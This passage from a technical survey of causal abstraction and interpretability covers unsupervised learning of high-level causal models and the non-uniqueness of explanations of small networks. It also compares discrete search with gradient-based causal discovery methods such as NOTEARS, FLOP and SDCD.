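The average correlation of 0.83 is less impressive given that the baseline is well above zero. In six of the settings, the team randomly rotated the true factors, so that each became a mixture of the original factors, and the learned factors still had a correlation of between 0.64 and 0.70 with these mixtures. UCAD's result was much higher than this baseline in one setting (0.93 against 0.69) but only slightly higher in another (0.73 against 0.68).

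In the linear settings with 16 variables, a linear formula could reconstruct all the true factors perfectly from the learned ones, yet the mean correlation was only 0.87 or 0.88. UCAD had captured all the information but had sometimes mixed the factors together. The anchor theorem rules out such mixing when its assumptions hold, as they should have here, so the optimisation is probably at fault. Saulus and colleagues also report that results and the best training settings varied considerably between graphs.

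The fully non-linear results are no higher than those for rotated factors in the other settings. Some of this drop is unavoidable because the theory allows any relabelling of the values, which can lower the correlation even when recovery is perfect. A measure that also detects non-linear relationships gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64. Scores on other measures that should be equally unaffected by relabelling did not improve as much, and Saulus and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy.

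All these scores concern the values of the factors. The paper does not report how many arrows UCAD recovered, although an analyst needs them as well as the variables.

### The networks that test divisibility by 6

The team then applied UCAD to real but very small neural networks. They trained five to decide whether a number from 0 to 999,999 is divisible by 6. Each had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and reached almost perfect accuracy. A person would usually check that the last digit is even and that the digits sum to a multiple of 3.

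For each network, UCAD learned three factors without labels from recordings of the 96 hidden activations. The recordings covered 200,000 ordinary inputs and 48,000 runs in which one neuron was set to a value it takes on some other input, 500 for each neuron.

To interpret the factors, the team compared them with concepts that a network might use, and with divisibility by 5, 7 and 11 as controls. The randomised dependence coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and also detects non-linear relationships, averaged 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for the controls. The scores for individual concepts, each with its best-matching factor, give a more mixed picture:

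| Concept | Dependence |
|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.03 |

The three highest scores average 0.58, not 0.72, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Only divisibility by 2 stands out, and it is the easiest concept to find because it depends on a single digit. The score for divisibility by 6 is partly due to evenness. Every multiple of 6 is even, so a factor that carried only evenness would have a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 6. Divisibility by 3 would be a more interesting discovery because it depends on all six digits, but its score is only 0.32, and its ordinary correlation with the best factor is 0.06. The sum of the digits scored hardly more than divisibility by 5.

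Saulus and colleagues point out that a low score does not necessarily mean that UCAD failed. The networks may use a different method, such as a shortcut that works only for numbers below a million. This is quite possible, since nobody has established how these networks do the task. But if a high score counts as a success and a low score may reveal something new about the networks, it is hard to say which result would count against UCAD. The artificial data avoid this problem, but their graphs were designed to meet UCAD's assumptions.

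#### What remains for a person to do

UCAD needs no expert to propose a model during training, but somebody has to choose the number of factors beforehand, and the theorems assume that this number is correct. Saulus and colleagues tried two and three factors for the divisibility task, where a person can make a sensible guess. They leave the effect of a wrong number to future work.

After training, each factor is an unnamed column of numbers. The team could recognise one as evenness because evenness was already on their list. No such list would exist for a network that folds proteins. The mechanisms may also be much harder to read than a rule such as S = a + b, because they are linear formulas or small neural networks. The analyst also had to interpret Li and colleagues' buckets, but those were lists of inputs, which a person can at least read.

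The comparison with named concepts is also only a correlation. Interchange interventions could provide a stronger test. For example, the base could be 9 and the source 4. Neither is divisible by 6, because 9 is odd and 4 is not divisible by 3. If a factor encodes whether a number is even and the network uses it, copying that factor from the run on 4 into the run on 9 should make the network classify 9 as divisible by 6. The paper does not report such a test, and leaves steering networks through the factors to future work. The learned model could not have predicted the result by itself, because the network's output was not among the 96 variables.

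No one has yet tried UCAD on anything close to the size of a language model, either. A single layer of Alpaca has 4,096 activations at each token. The number of arrow probabilities would grow only in proportion to the number of activations, but training on 96 neurons already took 60 attempts per network. Saulus and colleagues accept that larger models will need better optimisation procedures.

### Deciding what the high-level model should keep

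A high-level model leaves out most of what happens in the network, so the training objective has to specify what to keep. UCAD's objective rewards factors that predict activations, whether or not those activations affect the answer. Two related methods use different criteria.

Zhu, Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction*, also assume no information about the high-level model. They note that several models are typically consistent with the low-level one, including trivial ones, such as a model with one variable that never changes, which makes no wrong predictions about interventions. So they add a second loss, which favours the model that captures most of the variation in the low-level variables. This resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

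The added loss selects a model well only if large variation is important. In a language model, the wording of a prompt might change the activations far more than the quantity that determines the answer does. In the price-tagging task, the variable for the lower bound occupied only 5–10% of the activation space. The method also has a narrower scope than UCAD because, according to Saulus and colleagues, it requires linear causal models and linear translations, and each low-level variable can belong to only one factor.

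Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023), in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, start from an outcome to explain. Their low-level models are scientific simulations, such as one of masses connected by springs, with random forces acting on each mass. If the outcome is the horizontal speed of the centre of mass, the simulation's many variables reduce to one cause, the sum of the horizontal forces over time.

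The method learns a few high-level causes Z of the chosen outcome Y by reducing

$$\mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat{P}^{(i)}(Y,Z)\,\big\|\,P^{(\omega(i))}(Y,Z)\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first distribution comes from making an intervention i in the simulation and translating the result. The second comes from applying the translated intervention, ω(i), to the high-level model. The loss is zero only if the two distributions agree for almost all interventions.

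The interventions are shifts, which add an amount to a variable and leave its usual causes in place. Kekić and colleagues prefer them because setting many variables to fixed values at once would let some interventions block the effects of others. For example, pushing a mass has no effect further along the chain if its neighbour is held still.

A neural network's output is an obvious outcome to explain, so this approach would avoid factors unrelated to it. It also needs only low-level data. However, Kekić and colleagues fix the high-level graph in advance. The causes are independent of one another, each has one arrow to the outcome, and in the practical version the outcome is a weighted sum of the causes. A weighted sum cannot express O = S × c, and the graph has no place for intermediate steps. In Li and colleagues' logic task, for example, o₁ and o₂ feed o₄, which then feeds the output,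 but in this graph o₄ could not appear between its parents and the output.

### Why data from both levels do not solve the problem

Several other methods learn a translation between a low-level and a high-level causal model, but they assume some information about both. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* describes earlier methods that require both complete models, or at least the high-level graph. Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, learn the translation from observations and interventions instead. This is useful when two laboratories have measured the same process at different levels of detail and want to know how their measurements correspond.

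A neural network provides only one of the two tables. Researchers can record every activation, but they can't record S. They can compute a column for S from the inputs, but only after deciding that a + b is a variable worth considering. The high-level data would therefore already contain the hypothesis that the method was supposed to find. The only remaining task would be to locate S in the network, which DAS already does.

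*Causal Abstraction Learning Based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) presents a method that works without interventions, access to either causal model, or matching samples from the two levels. But it still requires the distribution of the high-level variables, and for an unfamiliar network nobody knows what those variables are.

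## The view that a network does not determine one high-level model

A human hypothesis, a discrete search and end-to-end optimisation can each produce a high-level model that fits a network well, but none of these methods shows that its model is the only one that does. Sceptics argue that many incompatible models can pass the same tests. If so, a better search would still return one of them without showing that the others exist.

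### Two formulas that always agree

Here are two formulas with three true-or-false inputs:

- (p and q) or r
- (p or r) and (q or r)

Two causal models can compute the same function, "(p and q) or r", using different intermediate variables. The first computes M = p and q, then outputs "M or r". The second computes N₁ = p or r and N₂ = q or r, then outputs "N₁ and N₂". Both give the same output on all eight inputs, so we cannot tell from a network's ordinary behaviour which of them it follows.

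An interchange intervention can. For example, the base input could have p = 0, q = 1 and r = 0, and the source input p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1, where 1 means true. The correct output is 0 for the base and 1 for the source.

| Variable swapped | Value in base | Value in source | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 or 0 = 0 |
| N₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 = 1 |

If the swapped activations carry M, the output should stay at 0. If they carry N₁, it should change to 1, because N₂ is already 1 in the base.

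Many swaps are less informative, because the two predictions differ on only 20 of the 64 possible pairs of inputs. An analyst who had located M perfectly but believed it was N₁ would therefore still get an IIA of 44/64, or about 69%.

Li and colleagues' logic task had the same structure, and their swaps favoured the first formula. The sceptics question whether a perfect score for one model rules out a perfect score for another, perhaps in other neurons or under a different alignment.

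### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks so small that they could test this by brute force. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, and then looked for explanations made of logic gates in two ways:

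- **Circuit first.** They listed every sub-network, removed everything outside it, and kept those that still computed XOR without error. For each neuron in these circuits, they then looked for every logic gate that was consistent with its activations.
- **Algorithm first.** They took formulas for XOR, tried every way of assigning the intermediate gates to groups of neurons, and kept the assignments with an IIA of 100%.

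In this network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. Each had 536 interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total. Only two formulas were tried with the second method, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways.

There are so many interpretations partly because one neuron can be read as several different logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.6 when neither input is true, 0.1 when one is true and −0.2 when both are. If we count everything above 0.3 as "on", the neuron computes "neither input is true". If we count everything above 0 as "on", it computes "the inputs are not both true". The activations give no reason to prefer either threshold, and the choices for each neuron multiply with those for the others. Méloux and colleagues list a neuron in another XOR network that has exactly these two readings, with thresholds of 0.321 and −0.003.

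They repeated the search on many networks trained to compute a single logic gate. These are the averages per network:

| What they counted | Test it had to pass | Average number |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Same outputs as the full network | 52.3 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | Consistent with the activations | 107,000 |
| Algorithms | IIA of 100% | 2.7 |
| Placements of those algorithms | IIA of 100% | 9.9 |

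As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks. However, Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They did not count the algorithms those circuits represent.

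#### How different the surviving models are

The largest counts of competing explanations come from the weakest tests, which only required a circuit interpretation to match the network's activations on ordinary inputs. Tests that used interventions were far more selective and left fewer than three algorithms per network on average.

The survivors can also be very similar. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas, and four of them passed:

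1. not (A and B), and (A or B)
2. not ((A and B) or not (A or B))
3. formula 2, and (A or B)
4. not (((A and B) or not (A or B)) or not (A or B))

Formula 2 is formula 1 rewritten with De Morgan's laws, and the other two each contain a repeated check. All four depend on the same two facts, whether both inputs are true and whether at least one is, so an analyst would learn much the same about the network from any of them. Interventions had ruled out 52 other formulas with identical behaviour.

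Méloux and colleagues also count two placements of the same algorithm as incompatible explanations. The difference matters to someone editing the network, who needs to know which neurons to change, but both placements give the same high-level model. The study proves that more than one high-level model can have perfect IIA. It is weaker evidence that these models conflict, and its list of models covers only one very small network.

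### What happens when any alignment map is allowed

The placements in these experiments used groups of neurons as they are. DAS first rotates the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment to be a rotation. Any reversible map would do, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, every algorithm that solves a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem covers all interchange interventions and needs five assumptions:

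- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
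- The network gives the right answer on every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory for networks with very large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

If the assumptions hold, an IIA of 100% is no evidence of which algorithm the network uses, because some map would achieve it for every algorithm.

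#### Why the theorem is true

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Suppose a network computes (a + b) × c, with 2, 3, 4 as the base input and 1, 2, 3 as the source input. An unrestricted map can re-encode the activations so that every coordinate identifies the whole input. The base might become (0.234, 0.234) and the source (0.123, 0.123).

We now assign the first coordinate to the variable S. A swap produces (0.123, 0.234), a combination that no ordinary input gives, so we can choose which activations the map turns it back into. We can recover both inputs from the two coordinates, so we can compute the high-level model's prediction, (1 + 2) × 4 = 12. We then define the map so that this combination becomes unused activations that make the network output 12. There are always enough unused activations, because the inputs are countable and the possible activations are not.

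The same method works for the rival model that computes P = a × c and Q = b × c. This model predicts 15 for the combination, so we define a different map that turns the combination into activations that make the network output 15. Both models then pass every test. In each case the map does the calculation, and the later layers only convert its result into an output.

#### What changes when the map must be linear

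A rotation cannot work as a lookup table. We can rewrite the DAS swap as

$$h^{*} = h(b) + R^{-1}P_1R\,\big(h(s) - h(b)\big)$$

The swap shifts the base activations by an amount that depends only on the difference between the source and base activations. Two pairs of inputs with the same difference get the same shift, so we can't choose the result for each pair separately. A rotation of 16 activations has only 120 adjustable angles, while the arithmetic task has a million pairs of inputs. If such a rotation passed all of those swaps, its success would almost certainly be due mostly to the network, not to how the rotation was fitted.

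Linearity protects less against accidental alignments as layers get wider. A rotation of Alpaca's 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million angles, and Wu and colleagues found accidental alignments even in a network of that size with random weights. Linearity also doesn't guarantee a unique model, since Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms per network without using any rotation.

#### Perfect scores on networks that cannot do the task

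The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps on real networks, using a reversible neural network as the map.

They began with the equality task from the first DAS experiment, in which the network has to classify whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. With a rotation, the scores of the two better candidates fell sharply in the third layer. With a non-linear map, their scores were nearly perfect in every layer. An analyst who used only rotations might have concluded that the third layer no longer holds the variables separately, but this conclusion depends on the choice of map.

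The third candidate, which stores the identity of the first object, still scored only about 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small, because the information seems to be present in the activations. So a non-linear map does not make every candidate succeed in practice, at least at the sizes they tried.

With the most complex map, the IIA for the model with both equalities exceeded 80% even when the network had random weights.

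Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, IIA was perfect for randomly initialised networks of every size. They could also align the algorithm, though less accurately, with the trained versions of the two smallest networks, which never learn the task.

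The theorem assumes that the network answers correctly, so it does not cover these results. They are possible because every scored run includes a swap, through which the map can supply the right answer.

### Limiting the map and testing it on new inputs

Most researchers already restrict the alignment map to a rotation, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks do not always store variables in linear subspaces. For instance, some language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. An analyst may reject a correct high-level model if the map is too simple, but every model fits if the map is too flexible. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be.

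Researchers had the same argument about probes. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or penalising probes that need long descriptions, but none of these became the accepted solution.

Comparing maps of different complexity is still useful. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout, even before any training, so its score did not show what the network had learned. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training went on. The linear map scored close to perfect only on the fully trained network, and its score roughly followed the network's own accuracy.

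This pattern makes the linear result more believable. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined towards this reading but cannot justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so it may have learned part of the task.

Testing on unfamiliar inputs is a more direct check, because a lookup table has no entry for an input it has never seen. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. Their maps did generalise to new examples with familiar names, so the test has to change more than the individual examples. Wu and colleagues' tests on Alpaca come closer to this, because they changed the price range and the answer words.

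Testing on new inputs does not narrow the choice when several models really fit the network. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, and Méloux and colleagues had already tested all of them. Generalisation tests can expose a map that performs the computation credited to the network, but they cannot distinguish two models that make the same correct predictions on every input.

### Preferring simpler models

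When several models pass, choosing the shortest can give the wrong answer. This rule would choose "(p and q) or r", which has two operations, over "(p or r) and (q or r)", which has three, even if the network had learned the second. Analysts should therefore use simplicity only after interventions have failed to separate the candidates.

In the XOR example, a preference for simplicity would rightly discard the two formulas with redundant steps. The choice between the other two depends on whether "not" counts as a step, which is a question about notation. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it has one more node.

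Stronger assumptions, such as UCAD's anchor assumption, can sometimes produce a unique answer, although trained networks may not satisfy the anchor assumption. Méloux and colleagues instead suggest stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's activations or give a causal reason for leaving some out. The usual IIA test lets an analyst leave activations out without explaining why.

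### Which evidence supports which claim

An analyst who cannot rule out every alternative can still make a more limited claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out what different kinds of evidence allow researchers to conclude. They use the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

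| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: some activations predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it will work against new jailbreaks |
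| Counterfactual: on one prompt, a certain change would have caused a refusal | The claim about that prompt | The same claim about other prompts, without a further causal model |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. The result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They attribute it to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the papers' findings are unreliable.

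Interchange interventions belong on the middle rung. A high IIA shows that changing these activations is enough to produce the predicted outputs on the tested inputs. It does not show that these activations are necessary, since another pathway might do the same job. An analyst with a high IIA can say they have found a model of the network, but needs more evidence to say that no other high-level model would fit.

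Interventions and counterfactuals are harder to distinguish for a network than for a patient, because an analyst can rerun the same prompt with one change, but a doctor can't treat the same person twice from the same starting point. Joshi and colleagues still require a causal model that specifies what stays fixed in the second run. They leave open when swapping activations in a transformer amounts to a true counterfactual.

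Their most useful idea for our question is the equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that we cannot distinguish with the available evidence. The two formulas with p, q and r are in the same class if we only observe outputs, but in different classes once we swap M or N₁. An analyst could report the whole class, or what its members have in common. For the XOR network, the four surviving formulas all depend on the same two facts, so an analyst could report that dependence without choosing a formula.

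How small the class needs to be depends on the analyst's goal. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classification needs only enough structure to keep two groups linearly separable. Steering behaviour may require the right subspace for a concept, and editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual variables. They offer these as starting points for research, not as established requirements.

### Accepting more than one description

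Some researchers do not think uniqueness matters. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic position that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control a network. They note that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

Joshi and colleagues object that passing a test is informative only if explanations that fail in the situation that matters would also fail the test. If an analyst tested only the 44 pairs of inputs on which M and N₁ give the same prediction, both models would look equally useful, but someone who relied on the wrong one would be misled on any of the other 20 pairs. The comparison with physics works only for models that agree on every intervention anyone will care about.

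Having two models of one network is less of a problem when they describe it at different levels of detail, as the two boundary models did for Alpaca. Méloux and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases by searching for conflicting explanations at a single level.

#### When a coarse model merges states with different effects

A coarser model treats several low-level states as one. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) explain that standard definitions allow this only if the merged states have the same effects on everything that follows. They call this the abstract invariance condition. For example, total cholesterol violates this condition as a cause of heart disease because it combines a type that raises the risk with one that lowers it.

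They illustrate the problem with three insurance plans. Under plans 1 and 3, the insurer approves a claim with probability 0.9, and under plan 2 with probability 0.1. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, so an analyst merges them into a single value, "cheap". The effect of choosing a cheap plan is now ambiguous, since the probability of approval could be 0.9 or 0.1.

Xia and Bareinboim solve this by treating "cheap" as a mixture of the plans it covers. In their example, one company offers plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, and another company does the reverse. With these proportions, a cheap plan from the first company leads to approval with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For the second company, the probability is 0.26. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the choice of plan, but in the coarse model it affects approval even when we know the plan is cheap. The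 coarse graph therefore needs an extra arrow from company to approval, which shows that the choice of which states to merge can change the causal graph.

The same can happen in a neural network. Suppose a network answers whether (a + b) × c is more than 30, and an analyst proposes a variable that records only whether a + b is at least 5. If the network uses the full sum and the base input has c = 4, swapping in a sum of 5, 6 or 7 makes it answer no, and swapping in 8 or more makes it answer yes. The proposed variable is true for all of these sums, so the high-level model predicts the same answer for each and must get some wrong. Its IIA depends on how often each sum appears among the source inputs, so two analysts who sample those inputs differently can get different scores for the same model of the same network.

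## Which kind of method recovers causal graphs more reliably

An analyst needs a dependable way of finding a high-level model, even if a network has several acceptable ones. Most direct comparisons between discrete search and gradient-based optimisation come from causal discovery. Researchers simulate data from a known graph, run each method on the data, and count the errors in the graphs it returns. The methods are given the variables, so these tests measure only how well they find the arrows between them.

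The usual measure is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of arrows one must add, delete or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one. Some studies compare Markov equivalence classes instead of single graphs. A graph with no arrows has an SHD equal to the number of true arrows, so a method with a higher SHD does worse than predicting no arrows at all.

### How variance can reveal the causal order

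NOTEARS and its early successors did remarkably well in such tests. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, traced much of this success to a pattern in the simulated data. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph.)

Suppose X1 has a variance of 1 and X2 = 1.5 × X1 + noise, where the noise also has a variance of 1. The variance of X2 is then 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25. If X3 depends on X2 in the same way, its variance is about 8.3. Variance builds up from cause to effect as noise is added at each step, so sorting the three variables by variance gives the causal order.

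Common benchmarks draw each arrow's weight at random, with a size between 0.5 and 2. Two-thirds of these weights are larger than 1 in size, and a weight that large guarantees that the effect varies more than its cause. Reisach and colleagues measured how often variance increases along the arrows using varsortability, the share of directed paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from. Chance level is 0.5, and their simulated graphs averaged more than 0.94.

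NOTEARS can exploit this because it minimises squared prediction error. A variable with no parents contributes its whole variance to the error, and a variable with a parent contributes only the part that the parent can't predict. For X1 and X2, the sums are as follows:

| Data | Error with X1 → X2 | Error with X2 → X1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56 |
| X1 multiplied by 10 | 100 + 1 = 101 | 3.25 + 30.77 = 34.02 |
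| Both standardised | 1 + 0.31 = 1.31 | 1 + 0.31 = 1.31 |

In the original units, the true direction has the smaller error. Recording X1 in centimetres instead of decimetres would reverse the preferred arrow without changing the causal relationship. Standardising, which rescales every variable to a variance of 1, leaves the two directions tied. The BIC for linear models with Gaussian noise avoids the problem because it adds the logarithms of the residual variances. In the original units, log 1 + log 1 and log 3.25 + log 0.31 are both zero (apart from rounding), so the two directions correctly get the same score.

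Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple method, sortnregress, to find out how much the pattern matters. It sorts the variables by variance, predicts each one from those before it, and drops the weak predictors. On simulated graphs of 10 to 50 variables with 1,000 observations each, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, another gradient method. On standardised data, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise in every variable did far worse.

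A greedy discrete search using the same squared error had the same drop, so the choice of score explains part of the failure, whether or not the method uses gradients.

Standardised data can still contain clues to causal direction. In our chain, the correlation is 0.83 between X1 and X2 and 0.94 between X2 and X3. Correlations tend to rise along such chains, and Reisach and colleagues used this pattern to guess the chains' direction correctly more often than chance. Real data may contain fewer such clues. In a dataset of signalling protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57, and neither family of methods was consistently better.

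### Whether the score or the optimiser is at fault

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, dispute that variance order is the main explanation. They built a model with three variables whose variances rise in exactly the causal order, but a wrong graph has a smaller squared error than the true one (1.92 against 2). NOTEARS, GOLEM and an exhaustive search all returned the wrong graph, even with a million observations.

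Their alternative explanation is that standardising makes the noise variances unequal, and squared error reliably favours the true graph only if those variances are nearly equal. In the example with X1 and X2, both noise variances start at 1, but after standardisation they are 1 and 0.31. In random graphs with 50 variables and a degree of 4, the largest noise variance after standardisation was on average about 2,000 times the smallest.

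The obvious remedy is a score that allows each variable its own noise variance. One version of GOLEM, a method Ng helped develop, uses such a score. Ng and colleagues tested this version on graphs with 50 variables and about 50 arrows, using a million observations. They also ran PC, which infers a graph from tests of conditional independence, and FGES, a fast version of greedy equivalence search.

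| Method | Type | Mean SHD |
|---|---|---|
| GOLEM with separate noise variances | Gradient | 120.3 |
| No arrows at all | – | 50 |
| PC | Discrete | 1.6 |
| FGES | Discrete | 0.6 |

The data were not standardised and had a varsortability of 0.97, so the failure can't be due to a missing variance pattern. In a second test, with less equal noise, Ng and colleagues ran NOTEARS and three other gradient methods with the same kind of score. All four still had an SHD above 70 with a million observations, while the SHD of PC and FGES fell to between 5 and 6. The choice among four penalties on cycles made little difference.

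Going beyond 10,000 observations barely helped the gradient methods, which suggests they were stuck in local optima. GOLEM's results depended heavily on its starting point. When Ng and colleagues started it from the graph that FGES had found, it did about as well as FGES, whether or not the data were standardised.

Gradient descent did succeed when the score suited the data. The simpler version of GOLEM recovered graphs of 15 variables almost perfectly when the noise variances were equal and it had a million observations.

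Ng and colleagues also questioned how earlier studies turned trained weights into arrows. The usual practice is to delete weights below 0.3, which works well when every true weight is at least 0.5, as in the standard benchmarks. In simulations with weaker arrows, the same cut-off deleted many of them, and an analyst with real data does not know the smallest true weight.

### Discrete search on linear data

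*Embracing Discrete Search* (Wienöbst, Henckel and Weichwald, 2025) makes the strongest case for discrete methods. Its algorithm, FLOP, searches through orders of the variables. It takes one variable, tries it at every other position in the order, chooses parents for the affected variables from those that come earlier, and keeps the position with the best BIC. When no move improves the score, FLOP swaps a few variables at random and searches again from there. The user sets the number of restarts.

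Two shortcuts make these restarts practical. When FLOP chooses a variable's parents, it starts from the previous choice, since moving one variable usually changes little. It also updates the score instead of recalculating it. On graphs with 100 variables, FLOP ran more than 100 times faster than BOSS, the discrete method it builds on, with similar accuracy.

The main test used random graphs with 50 variables, about 200 arrows and 1,000 standardised observations. With 100 restarts, FLOP had an average SHD of 1.34 and recovered the exact equivalence class in 60% of cases, taking about five seconds per graph. DAGMA, a successor to NOTEARS, had an average SHD of 195, hardly better than a graph with no arrows. The version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise had an SHD of 177 and took more than 200 seconds.

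These numbers make gradient methods in general look weaker than they are. DAGMA minimises squared error, so standardised data violate its assumptions, and it did much better on data in their original scale. Wienöbst and colleagues ran GOLEM only with its default settings.

Wienöbst and colleagues also fitted weights to the graphs that FLOP had found and calculated DAGMA's loss for them. The loss was lower than for the graphs and weights that DAGMA had returned, so DAGMA had failed to minimise its own loss, whether or not that loss is a good one to use.

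Discrete search can also get stuck in local optima. Wienöbst and colleagues simulated data from the graph of the Alarm network, a medical monitoring model with 37 variables and 46 arrows. FLOP recovered the exact equivalence class in only 2% of cases without restarts, but in 82% with 100 restarts. Greedy equivalence search recovered it in 16% of cases, and DAGMA in none.

Extra search helps only if the true graph has the best score. On Pathfinder, a network with 109 variables, with more restarts, FLOP found graphs that scored better but had more errors. On another family of graphs, FLOP with 100 restarts matched or beat the true graph's score in 94% of cases but recovered the exact class in only 10%.

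The study also notes that, given unlimited data generated by a sparse graph over the measured variables, discrete methods can recover the graph with a polynomial number of tests or score evaluations. This qualifies the common argument that discrete search is hopeless because the problem is NP-hard, since the usual proofs rely on data with unmeasured variables.

### The best evidence for gradient methods

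Discrete search has the advantage when relationships are linear, because a computer can score each candidate graph almost instantly. When the mechanisms are neural networks, scoring a new graph means retraining them, whereas gradient descent can learn the mechanisms and the arrows together.

Nazaret, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Differentiable Causal Discovery*, developed a method for this harder case, called SDCD. It has two stages:

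1. Train a small neural network to predict each variable from all the others, without any penalty on cycles. Rule out arrows from variables that contribute little to the prediction.
2. Train the remaining arrows again, with a gradually increasing penalty on cycles.

With unlimited data and the usual assumptions, the first stage keeps every true arrow and can remove most of the false ones. If there are 1,000 variables and none has more than two parents, at most about 8,000 of the 999,000 possible arrows remain.

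The penalty in the second stage is the spectral radius, which Saulus and colleagues later used for data without layers. Earlier penalties become extremely small or extremely large as the number of variables grows. For a cycle of ten variables whose edges each have the value 0.5 in the penalty's matrix, the spectral radius is 0.5, but the NOTEARS penalty is about three billionths, so the cycle has almost no effect on the optimisation. Nazaret and colleagues found that such numerical problems made one earlier gradient method crash on graphs of 50 variables.

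They simulated 10,000 standardised observations per graph, with neural networks as the mechanisms and about four arrows per variable. Their discrete competitor was GIES, a version of greedy equivalence search that can also use interventions. The table gives the average SHD:

| Variables | True arrows, about | SDCD | GIES | NOTEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 14.7 | 27.8 | 35.3 |
| 20 | 80 | 35.7 | 123.4 | 75.4 |
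| 50 | 200 | 69.9 | no result | 183.4 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 621.7 | no result | no result |

SDCD also handled 4,000 variables in less than two hours and 45 minutes, with an SHD of about 7,600 on a graph with about 16,000 true arrows. This is a large advance for gradient methods, though far from the near-perfect recovery FLOP achieved on easier data.

SDCD was the only method in the comparison that improved consistently as the researchers intervened on more variables, but it was less accurate than an older gradient method on small, very dense graphs.

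The comparison with GIES is weak evidence about gradient descent itself, because GIES assumes linear relationships and these data did not have them. DAGMA had a similar disadvantage in the tests against FLOP, where it assumed equal noise variances. Each side's best result came partly from data that suited its own score. Wienöbst and colleagues did not test SDCD, so neither study compares the two strongest methods with each other.

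Wienöbst and colleagues also tested non-linear data, using graphs with 25 variables and about 50 arrows. When neural networks generated the data, a non-linear version of DAGMA recovered the graphs best, but took over five minutes per graph. Non-linear DAGMA had no advantage over discrete methods that assumed linearity when the relationships were another kind of smooth random curve.

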